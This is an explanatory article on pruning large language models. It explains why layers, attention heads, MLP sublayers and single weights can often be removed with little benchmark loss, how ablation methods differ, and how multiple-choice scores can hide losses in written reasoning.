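# Pruning and modularity in large language models: why components can be removed and whether training produces specialised parts

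## What do pruning, redundancy and specialisation mean in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Almost all are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Pruning is the permanent removal of parts from a model after training, usually to make it smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed up to roughly half the layers of Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, before its scores on question-answering tests dropped sharply.

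Deleting part of a model may barely change its test results for two main reasons. The part may be redundant, meaning that other parts already did the same work. Or it may be specialised, meaning that it mattered only for some tasks and the test didn't include them. An engineer can safely delete a redundant part, but deleting a specialised one removes an ability, and the loss goes unnoticed until someone needs that ability.

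Researchers who study how these models work internally face a similar disagreement. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) contrast the view that successive layers do overlapping work to refine a prediction with the view that particular parts have distinct roles. They consider it an open question how the two views fit together.

### The parts of a transformer

Much of this research relies on the description of the transformer architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and a final matrix turns the result into a score for every possible next token.

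A layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer has thousands of neurons and processes each token's vector separately. Heads and neurons are groups of weights, the individual numbers that training adjusts. A neuron multiplies the incoming vector by one set of weights to get a single number, passes that number through a nonlinear function, and adds a second set of weights, scaled by the result, to the output. Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, split each MLP sublayer into many smaller ones, the experts, and a router activates a few of them for each token.

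A component is any part of a model that can be removed, from a single weight to an expert or a whole layer. The number of components depends on the size of the parts being counted. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five small open models. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP sublayers in total, and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B has 1,188. The five models each have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, and billions of weights.

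A whole layer is removable because of the way its output joins the vector. Gromov and colleagues write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f(x^{(\ell)}),$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that enters the layer and $f(x^{(\ell)})$ is what the layer's two sublayers compute from it, using that layer's own weights. The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. It does no processing itself, as Elhage and colleagues point out: at any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After $L$ layers it equals

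$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f(x^{(\ell)}).$$

Deleting a layer removes one term from this sum, and the stream $x^{(\ell)}$ passes unchanged to the next layer. If each layer's output replaced its input instead of adding to it, deleting a layer would remove the input that the next layer depends on.

Deleting the layer still changes the output of every later layer, because layer $\ell+1$ now computes its output from $x^{(\ell)}$ alone, without the deleted layer's contribution $f(x^{(\ell)})$. Gromov and colleagues infer that a layer is safe to delete when $f(x^{(\ell)})$ is small relative to $x^{(\ell)}$. They also expect deleting an early layer to do more harm than deleting a late one, since the error affects more layers.

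### Pruning, healing and ablation

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, regardless of their position. Structured pruning removes whole units such as neurons, heads or layers, which leaves smaller matrices and saves computation on ordinary hardware. After either kind, engineers often retrain the model briefly to repair part of the damage, a step called healing. Gromov and colleagues healed their models on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, which improved question-answering scores only modestly but next-token prediction a great deal. Siam (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed neurons from models specialised in mathematics and programming. Accuracy fell sharply once pruning passed 15–20%, and retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy.

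A score measured after healing therefore reflects both the abilities that survived pruning and those that retraining restored. To learn what a component contributed to the original model, researchers use ablation, which means switching the component off or replacing its output during a test. According to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), ablation identifies the components that are risky to remove but does not show how much performance retraining could recover.

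Switching a component off is less simple than it sounds. A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes, so the experimenter has to put something in its place. If $A(x)$ is the component's output on input $x$, there are three usual choices:

- Zero ablation replaces $A(x)$ with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces $A(x)$ with the component's average output over many inputs.
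- Resample ablation replaces $A(x)$ with $A(x')$, the component's output on another input $x'$ drawn at random.

Deleting a layer is the same as zero-ablating its output, because setting $f(x^{(\ell)}) = 0$ in the update leaves $x^{(\ell)}$ unchanged.

The choice of replacement matters because the replacement can itself do harm. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the damage into deletion, where information about the input is lost, and spoofing, where the replacement carries false information or conflicts with the rest of the computation in a way that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed. To estimate its share, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences in which Mary gives something away and the right next word is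 "John". For the median head or MLP sublayer, the increase in loss from the best constant was 11.1% of the increase from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. Most of a typical component's apparent importance on this task under those three methods therefore came from the replacement value.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, prefers mean ablation to zeroing because it keeps a component's average output, which later layers are calibrated to. How much the choice of method matters depends on the experiment. In *Through the Looking Glass*, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points when the experimenters replaced the components that a prediction depended on. When they kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resampling.

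If zero-ablating a single component doesn't lower a model's performance on a test, that is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't need the component for that test. A drop in performance is weaker evidence that the component did important work.

### Modularity and training

Specialisation describes a single component, while modularity describes the whole network and can be structural or functional. A network is structurally modular if its connections are dense within modules and sparse between them, as *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) puts it. It is functionally modular if different abilities depend on different components. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats functional modularity as a matter of degree, where a system shows some specialisation if each function uses only part of it, and is modular if that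 specialisation is very pronounced.

The standard test for functional modularity is the double dissociation, which comes from neuroscience. In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. A related quantity, separability, is how far pruning can remove one ability while keeping another.

A network's structure is a poor guide to how its functions are divided. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) describes networks with moderately high structural modularity and almost no functional modularity. Functional modularity can also exist where no single neuron is specialised. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation between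 two of them. In one type of network, ablating sets of neurons scored 0.00 on their dissociation index, while ablating directions in activity space, each a combination of many neurons, scored 0.47. Pruning removes neurons, heads and layers, so a pruning experiment can miss functional modules that are spread across them.

Training sets a language model's weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a random batch of data and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error on that batch. The name is also used loosely for variants such as Adam. Many settings of the weights fit the same data equally well, and implicit bias is the training procedure's tendency to reach some of these rather than others without an explicit penalty. A redundant network and a specialised one could have the same training error. If SGD reliably produces one kind, the cause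 may be its implicit bias, the data, the architecture or a penalty that the designers added.

### Four reasons why a removal may cost nothing

**The component was idle.** Its output on the test inputs was close to zero, so removing it changed little. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that, on average across 14 models, they could zero more than 12% of attention heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, within 1% of the original. But they chose the heads separately for each input, so the result doesn't show that an engineer could permanently delete 12% of them. A head may be idle on one text and active on the next. They cite earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which the damage from zeroing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site for program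 code.

**The component was duplicated.** Other components were already doing the same work. Wang tested this on copying by giving the model a block of random tokens twice and measuring how much better it predicted the second block. Much of this gain comes from induction heads, which find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In GPT-2-medium, ablating the five strongest induction heads destroyed only 4.7% of the gain. Ablating the other 42 heads in their group destroyed 75.4%, and ablating all 47 destroyed 93.4%, more than the sum of the two smaller ablations. (Ablating random sets of 47 heads destroyed about 2%.) The 42 heads can therefore nearly replace the five, but not the reverse. The amount of redundancy also varies between models. In the smaller GPT-2, ablating the top five heads destroyed 60.8% of the gain.

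In **self-repair**, later components change their output after an ablation and offset part of the loss, without any retraining. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this in Pythia-410M, a small research model. They coarsely rounded the weights of ten attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in the sentence. The heads' direct contribution to the correct answer fell by 1.70 logits (the raw scores from which a model's probabilities come), but the final margin fell by only 0.54. Some of the repair comes from heads that normally lower the answer's score and lower it less when the signal weakens. A benchmark reflects only the 0.54 drop. To tell repair from duplication, an experimenter has to record the other components' outputs before and after the ablation, because repairing components change their output and duplicates don't.

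**A specialised component can look redundant if the test does not use its ability.** *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) used a language benchmark to identify redundant attention heads. Removing them left scores on that benchmark intact or slightly better, but the models recited substantially fewer passages of their training data word for word. The heads had contributed to this recitation, which the benchmark did not test.

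The four reasons lead to different expectations once the experimenter goes beyond a single removal and a single test.

| Reason | Remove one component | Remove many | Test other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | No loss, and no change elsewhere in the network | No loss while every removed component is idle | Loss only on inputs where the component is active |
| Duplicated | Little loss | Sudden loss when too few copies remain, larger than the single losses added up | Little loss on any task that the copies also serve |
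| Repaired | Small loss, with visible changes in later components | Growing loss as repair runs out or the cut reaches the repairing components | Loss wherever no such repair exists |
| Ability not tested | No loss on the test | No loss until the cut reaches components that the test uses | Immediate loss on the tasks that the component serves |

A component can fit more than one row of the table. For example, a head that is idle on encyclopaedia text but active on program code is also specialised. An experimenter who has only encyclopaedia text can't tell that it is.

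### A toy case with four components

A network with four components could answer 90% of the questions correctly in each of two yes-or-no tasks, A and B, where guessing would give 50%. In a redundant version, all four components do the same work for both tasks, and any two of them are enough to maintain that accuracy. In a specialised version, task A needs components 1 and 2, and task B needs components 3 and 4.

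| Components removed | Redundant: task A | Redundant: task B | Specialised: task A | Specialised: task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 and 2 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 and 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The redundant network can lose any one or two components and still do both tasks, but if it loses more, it fails on both together. The specialised network shows a double dissociation. Removing components 1 and 2 reduces it to guessing on task A but leaves it at 90% on task B, and removing components 3 and 4 reverses the pattern.

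Suppose an engineer's benchmark contains only task B, and the engineer removes components 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Both networks score 90 until the third removal, when they drop to 50. The engineer couldn't tell the networks apart from these scores, although one of them has completely lost task A after two removals. Gromov and colleagues found the same pattern, a long flat stretch followed by a sudden drop, on question-answering tests, so their result is compatible with either explanation.

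Removing components 3 and 4 while keeping 1 and 2 would show the difference between the redundant and specialised networks even on task B. But an engineer who wants a smaller model has little reason to try this, because the usual goal is the cut that lowers the benchmark score least, and in the specialised network that means removing components 1 and 2. If the benchmark includes task A, removing component 1 is enough to show the difference, because the redundant network still scores 90% on task A and the specialised network scores 50%.

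## How much of a trained model can be removed?

Engineers can delete about half of the individual weights in a large language model, and in some models up to half of the layers, before scores on common multiple-choice tests fall much. These figures depend on choosing the components well, so every pruning method has a selection rule that estimates how much harm each deletion would do. The engineer deletes the components with the lowest estimates. The best-known results are from 2023 and 2024, on models such as Meta's Llama-2 that have since been replaced, but researchers have repeated some of the experiments on later models.

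### Single weights

The classic selection rules for single weights come from *Optimal Brain Damage* (LeCun, Denker and Solla, 1989) and *Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992). Both estimate how much the training loss $L$ changes when the weights shift by a small amount $\delta$:

$$\Delta L \approx g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. At the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so only the second term matters. Deleting the weight $w_m$ means setting $\delta_m = -w_m$.

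Optimal Brain Damage uses only the diagonal of $H$, which treats each weight's effect as independent of the others. The estimated harm of deleting $w_m$, its saliency, is then

$$s_m = \tfrac{1}{2}\,H_{mm}\,w_m^2 .$$

A weight is cheap to delete if it is small or if the loss hardly curves in its direction. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the whole matrix, and it also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted one. The best adjustment, and the harm that remains after it, are

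$$\delta = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m}, \qquad s_m = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}} .$$

Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon differ most when components duplicate each other. Suppose a neuron computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and that over a sample of text both inputs have length 1 and a cosine similarity of $\rho$ (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated). Deleting $w_1$ alone causes a squared error of $w_1^2$ in the neuron's output. Also adding $\rho w_1$ to $w_2$ reduces the error to $w_1^2(1-\rho^2)$. With $\rho = 0.9$ only 19% of the error remains, and with identical inputs none does. Under Optimal Brain Surgeon, $w_1$ would therefore score as nearly harmless to delete, while under Optimal Brain Damage it could score as important.

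A language model has billions of weights, so its full Hessian is far too large to compute. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, got round this by pruning one weight matrix at a time. For a matrix $W$ and the inputs $X$ that it receives on some sample text, they look for a pruned matrix $\widehat{W}$ that minimises

$$\lVert WX - \widehat{W}X \rVert_2^2 .$$

This error is exactly quadratic, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas hold without approximation, and the Hessian has only one row and column for each input to the matrix. The algorithm works through the matrix from left to right. In each group of 128 columns, it deletes the weights whose removal increases the error least and adjusts the weights further right in the same row to compensate.

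SparseGPT could prune OPT-175B or BLOOM-176B, then the largest open models, in under 4.5 hours on a single GPU. It removed 50–60% of their weights with little increase in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The simplest alternative, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. On OPT-175B, it preserved accuracy only when removing up to 10% of the weights, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

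Magnitude pruning does badly because it ignores the inputs. Some inputs inside a large language model are about 100 times larger than typical ones, and a small weight on a huge input can matter more than a large weight on a tiny one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a rule called Wanda that multiplies the two:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2 ,$$

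where $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the norm (overall size) of input $j$ across 128 sample texts. A weight of 0.1 on an input of norm 50 scores 5, while a weight of 1 on an input of norm 1 scores 1. Magnitude pruning would delete the weight of 0.1 first, and Wanda the weight of 1.

Wanda compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, deletes the lowest-scoring half of each group, and leaves the rest unchanged. Sun and colleagues show that Wanda's squared score equals SparseGPT's if one drops a small stabilising constant and the Hessian's off-diagonal entries. Wanda is therefore close to Optimal Brain Damage applied to one matrix at a time.

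They compared the rules on seven tests. The scores are average accuracies after each rule deleted half the weights, with no healing.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 59.99% | 46.94% | 54.94% | 54.21% |
| LLaMA-65B | 66.97% | 62.74% | 66.30% | 66.67% |
| Llama-2-7B | 59.71% | 51.14% | 56.24% | 56.24% |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.08% | 60.93% | 67.28% | 67.03% |

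The largest models lost almost nothing, while the 7-billion-weight models lost three to six points under the two better rules. Frantar and Alistarh also found that larger models lose less at the same level of pruning.

SparseGPT and Wanda score almost the same when 50% of the weights are removed, which suggests that most of the deleted weights already contributed little to these tests. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to partly compensate for the deleted ones, and Wanda doesn't, so SparseGPT should score clearly higher if most deletions were harmless only because similar weights could compensate. The adjustment helps more under tighter constraints. Some graphics chips run faster if two of every four consecutive weights are zero, and under that pattern LLaMA-7B scored 50.60% with SparseGPT and 48.53% with Wanda.

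Results on later models are similar. *OPTIMA* (2025) recalculates the remaining weights with a more exact method than SparseGPT's. With half of Llama 3.1 8B's weights removed, average accuracy was 57.02% with either method. On Google's Gemma 2 2B pruned by Wanda, the recalculation lowered perplexity from 327 to 216, but average accuracy stayed at about 50%. Next-token prediction can therefore change a lot with little effect on multiple-choice scores.

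The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin published in 2019, is that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could reach about the same accuracy if trained alone from the same starting values. To find such a subnetwork, researchers train the full network, delete the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values, and repeat. Unlike pruning a finished model, which shows which weights the model still needs, this procedure shows which weights are enough to learn the task. Repeating the training takes a great deal of compute for a large language model.

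### Attention heads

Removing whole units usually harms performance more than removing the same number of scattered weights. Frantar and Alistarh note that good methods can remove 90% of the individual weights in ResNet50, an image classifier. Removing more than half of the weights as whole columns without losing accuracy is difficult, even with extensive retraining. Siam found a similar limit when pruning neurons in language models.

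Attention heads were a partial exception in two papers from 2019, both on models much smaller than today's. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita and colleagues) removed the large majority of heads from the encoder of translation models, the part that reads the source sentence, with little loss in performance. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig) deleted heads after training and could remove only about 20% of them from a translation model, and about 40% from Google's early language model BERT, before performance dropped noticeably, although some layers still worked with a single head. *DDCL-INCRT* (2026), a theoretical paper on transformer design, summarises both results as showing that a large majority of heads are dispensable and that the model mainly depends on a small specialised group. That description fits the first paper's results better than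 the second's.

Voita and colleagues also found evidence that attention heads specialise. They gave each head a gate that could close during further training, and added a penalty for every gate that stayed open. Heads with identifiable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or following a grammatical relation, were the last to be removed. If the heads had been interchangeable, their roles should not have predicted the order of removal. But the model kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take on new roles, and they may not be the ones that the original model relied on.

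Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the removable heads in modern language models differ from one text to the next. *ElastiFormer* (2024) reports a test of Gemma-2-2b-it, a chat model from Google, on school mathematics problems and programming tasks. Skipping a few heads hardly changed the model's predictions on either. As more heads were skipped, the damage followed a different curve for mathematics than for code.

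### Whole layers

To rank layers, researchers usually measure how much each one changes the residual stream. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call their measure Block Influence. For layer $i$ it is

$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X,t}\left[\frac{X_{i,t}^{\top}X_{i+1,t}}{\lVert X_{i,t}\rVert_2\,\lVert X_{i+1,t}\rVert_2}\right],$$

where $X_{i,t}$ is the vector for token $t$ on entering the layer, $X_{i+1,t}$ is the same token's vector on leaving it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens and sample texts. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A layer that leaves the direction unchanged has a score of 0. Men and colleagues computed the scores on a collection of books, deleted the lowest-scoring layers and did no healing.

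With about 27% of its weights removed in this way, Llama-2-7B kept 86% of its average score over 13 tests. Two other methods, LLM-Pruner and SliceGPT, make every layer narrower instead of deleting some, and at a similar size they kept 73% and 69%. Men and colleagues conclude that these models have more redundancy in depth than in width. But the losses varied widely between tests. Llama-2-7B's score fell only from 45.39 to 43.96 on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, but from 19.40 to 0.67 on XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles.

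Gromov and colleagues delete a single unbroken stretch of layers. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose the number of layers to delete, $n$.
2. For every possible starting layer $\ell$, run the model on sample texts and measure the angular distance between the vector entering layer $\ell$ and the vector entering layer $\ell+n$.
3. Find the starting layer $\ell^*$ for which the average distance is smallest.
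4. Delete layers $\ell^*$ to $\ell^*+n-1$, and connect the input of the first deleted layer directly to layer $\ell^*+n$.
5. If necessary, heal the model.

The angular distance for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$d\left(x^{(\ell)},x^{(\ell+n)}\right) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_T^{(\ell)}\cdot x_T^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x_T^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x_T^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right).$$

The distance is 0 for vectors with the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones. The formula uses only the last token's vector because, in these models, no other token's vector can contain information from the whole text.

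For a single layer, this distance and Block Influence measure almost the same thing, but they can lead to different choices when several layers are removed. Selecting by Block Influence removes layers that each make a small change, wherever they are, but ten small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one. The distance across the whole stretch of layers includes this combined change.

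In most models the smallest distances were between deep layers, though the last layer changed the stream a great deal. Gromov and colleagues therefore tried a simpler rule that needs no measurement, which is to keep the last layer and delete the $n$ layers before it. Accuracy fell quickly towards guessing without healing, but with healing the simple rule came close to the full algorithm. They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the join between the remaining layers and does not teach the model new facts.

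MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. As Gromov and colleagues deleted more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped sharply to that level. The drop came after removing 45–55% of layers in the Llama-2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% in Alibaba's Qwen family. The share of layers that can be removed before the drop can therefore differ more than twofold between models of similar size and design. Gromov and colleagues suggest that training smaller models on more data relative to their size may reduce this share, but they did not test this.

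Unlike accuracy on MMLU, which stayed flat and then collapsed, the loss on next-token prediction after healing rose slowly and steadily as layers were removed. Without healing, the loss jumped at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. In Llama-2-70B, scores fell from the first deletions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description. GSM8K scores may have fallen because the model must write many tokens before answering, so errors can build up. To check this, Gromov and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU too, and accuracy again stayed flat. They conclude that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

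Half the layers of Llama-2-70B can be removed with little loss of accuracy on MMLU and similar tests, but almost none can be removed without a substantial loss on GSM8K.

### Attention sublayers and MLP sublayers

Deleting a layer's attention sublayer affects a model very differently from deleting its MLP sublayer. Men and colleagues tested this on the last layer of Llama-2-7B. Deleting the whole layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only the attention sublayer raised it to 7.65, and deleting only the MLP sublayer raised it to 12.35.

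He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, extended the comparison to entire models. As in Block Influence, they used the cosine between the residual stream before and after each sublayer to measure how much the sublayer changed it. They then deleted the sublayers that changed it least, without healing. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, and it averaged 73.9% over eight tests before pruning.

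| Number deleted | Whole layers | MLP sublayers only | Attention sublayers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.7% | 72.5% | 73.7% |
| 16 | 54.4% | 65.9% | 73.8% |
| 32 | 49.3% | 55.7% | 73.8% |

Removing 32 of the model's 80 attention sublayers barely changed its average score. The score fell to 71.5% with 40 removed and to 66.9% with 48 removed. Most of a transformer's weights are in its MLP sublayers, so these removals cut a smaller share of the model than the sublayer counts may suggest. A fair comparison by weight would match one MLP sublayer with several attention sublayers.

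The column for MLP sublayers also includes a case where one test misses the damage. With 16 of these sublayers removed, Llama-2-70B scored 69.1% on MMLU, slightly above its original 68.5%. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, its score fell from 83.8% to 53.6%, little better than random guessing.

HellaSwag scores fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues began deleting whole layers from the deeper part of the model. In experiments by He and colleagues, deleting 32 attention sublayers barely changed the score, from 87.1% to 87.2%, while deleting 32 MLP sublayers reduced it to 64.2%. The drop on this test after deleting whole layers therefore probably comes mostly from losing the MLP sublayers.

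However, the two groups got different results when they removed whole layers. He and colleagues deleted 16 of the 80 layers of Llama-2-70B and measured 29.3% on MMLU, close to guessing. Gromov and colleagues saw no sharp drop in the same model before 40% of the layers were gone. Healing explains little of the gap, because it improved MMLU only modestly in Gromov and colleagues' experiments. The choice of layers is a more likely cause, since He and colleagues scored each layer separately and ignored the combined effect of removing several. If so, the number of layers a model can lose depends partly on how they are chosen.

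Later models also tolerate the loss of attention sublayers, and model size again has a strong effect. In the same 2024 experiments, removing half of the attention sublayers lowered Llama-3-70B's average on four tests from 75.1% to 73.3%. The same change lowered Llama-3-8B's average from 67.6% to 55.4%, though removing only a quarter had almost no effect. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, report a 1.8% performance loss from removing half of Llama-3-70B's attention sublayers, and again found that deleting MLP sublayers does severe damage. In the Gemma experiment in *ElastiFormer*, removing MLP sublayers likewise worsened predictions faster than removing attention heads.

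An engineer can also rank attention and MLP sublayers together and delete those with the lowest scores. On Llama-2-13B, He and colleagues found that this ranking selected only attention sublayers until 18 of the 40 were gone, and then began to include MLP sublayers. After 31 deletions in total, the model kept 90% of its MMLU score.

### Components that a model cannot lose

Removing a single weight can break some models that still work after losing billions of others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of LLaMA-7B to zero. Average accuracy on standard tests fell from 70.11% to 35.14%, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and the model produced gibberish. When they instead kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than it, accuracy fell only to 69.22%.

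They call such a weight a super weight, and found between one and six in each model they list. Each is in an MLP sublayer, usually in an early layer, in the matrix that writes the sublayer's output to the residual stream. To find one, they run one text through the model and look for a layer where both an input and an output of that matrix are unusually large. The weight that connects the two is the candidate.

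A super weight multiplies an already large input, creating an enormous value at one position in the residual stream. Later layers add to the stream without erasing this value, so it stays the same size through the model, whatever the text. Among other effects, it lowers the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the value by hand brought accuracy back only to about 50%, so the super weight must also act in other ways.

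The later layers learned to work with the enormous value in place, and without it they receive inputs that never occurred in training. The collapse therefore doesn't mean that one number stores the model's abilities. Much of the damage may be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion at the published positions in five models, including Llama-3-8B, and perplexity rose enormously in all of them. In OLMo-7B, an open research model, it rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, fell much less, from 73.3% to 60.5%. In five other models, among them Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, they deleted only the two largest weights in the relevant matrices and saw no effect. They infer that super weights are not universal. But Yu and colleagues had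 already found that a super weight need not be the largest, so these other models may have super weights at different positions.

There is less evidence for mixture-of-experts models. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) used Yu and colleagues' method to search several of these models for super weights and deleted every candidate. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text. Its three super weights were in the three experts that other researchers had already found to be essential. It still scored above chance on MMLU after the deletion, because the scoring only compared the probabilities of the four answer letters.

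In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that newer models also depend on small groups of neurons, which they call keystone neurons. They use "neuron" broadly, for any row or column of a weight matrix in an attention or MLP sublayer. To find the keystone neurons, they gave a model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual questions. They selected the neurons that were among the most active in their part of the model on all four prompts, then switched off a growing share of these until the model failed.

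In Llama-3.1-8B, only 30 of 1,245,184 neurons were keystone neurons. The chat version had 90, and switching them off reduced accuracy on MMLU, mathematics, multilingual problems and programming to zero. Switching off 90 random neurons left MMLU at 70.6%, against 71.3% originally. Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-8B also scored zero on all four tests without its 126 keystone neurons. With 126 random neurons off, its MMLU score held at 82.4%, but its score on a mathematics test fell from 94.2% to 63.8%, so even a tiny random cut can damage long reasoning.

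Repeating the search with different prompts found largely the same neurons, with an average overlap of 74–97% depending on the model. When Ji and colleagues replaced the keystone neurons' outputs with their average values in the Llama chat model, it still scored zero. A missing constant therefore can't explain the collapse, and the model must depend on the outputs varying from token to token.

The zeros probably overstate how much the models lost. Random guessing on MMLU would score about 25%, so a model that scored zero had probably stopped giving gradable answers. Qwen3-8B's perplexity on web text rose only from 15.74 to 19.53, so it kept most of its ability to predict text. But the Llama chat model's perplexity rose from 11.78 to 522.

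A model's tolerance for pruning is thus an average over components of very unequal importance. Wanda keeps a super weight because the weight and its input are both large, which gives it a high score. Deleting a random half of LLaMA-7B's weights would remove the super weight half the time.

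## Is anything lost when the benchmark score holds?

Often a lot is lost. A pruned model can keep most of its score on a multiple-choice exam and still be unable to write out a solution to a school mathematics problem. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, deleted eight attention sublayers or eight MLP sublayers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, without healing, and compared the results on the two kinds of test.

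| Test | Unpruned | 8 attention sublayers deleted | 8 MLP sublayers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 62.1% | 62.0% | 59.1% |
| Average of five multiple-choice tests | 69.3% | 69.8% | 64.3% |
| GSM8K (written mathematics) | 48.4% | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| NQ-Open (short written facts) | 27.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Deleting attention sublayers seemed to do almost no harm in the group's earlier experiments, but here it lowers the GSM8K score by 12 points. The model without the MLP sublayers also collapses on NQ-Open, where questions need only a short factual answer, so it has lost more than the ability to reason.

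### Why multiple-choice scores hold up

On most multiple-choice benchmarks the model never writes an answer. The evaluation program gives it the question, reads the probability that it assigns to each option, and counts the most probable option as its choice:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j \in C}\; p(j \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question and $C$ is the set of options. Suppose the unpruned model gives a logit of 12 to the correct letter, 10 to the best wrong letter and 11 to some unrelated word. After pruning, the three logits are 9, 8 and 10. The program still records a correct answer, because 9 is more than 8. A model writing freely would now produce the unrelated word.

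He and colleagues derive an approximation for how much pruning changes the whole next-token distribution:

$$D \approx \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_i p_i\,(\Delta z_i - m)^2, \qquad m = \sum_i p_i\,\Delta z_i .$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The probability of token $i$ before pruning is $p_i$, the change in its logit is $\Delta z_i$, the average change weighted by those probabilities is $m$, and the sampling temperature is $T$. If every logit changes by the same amount, the distribution stays the same and $D$ is zero. The distribution changes most when the logits of the most likely tokens change by different amounts. The option letters were usually not among those tokens, and their ranking often stayed the same after pruning.

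A second weakness of written answers is that each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with eight attention sublayers deleted produced a first output fairly close to the unpruned model's, but its later outputs diverged sharply.

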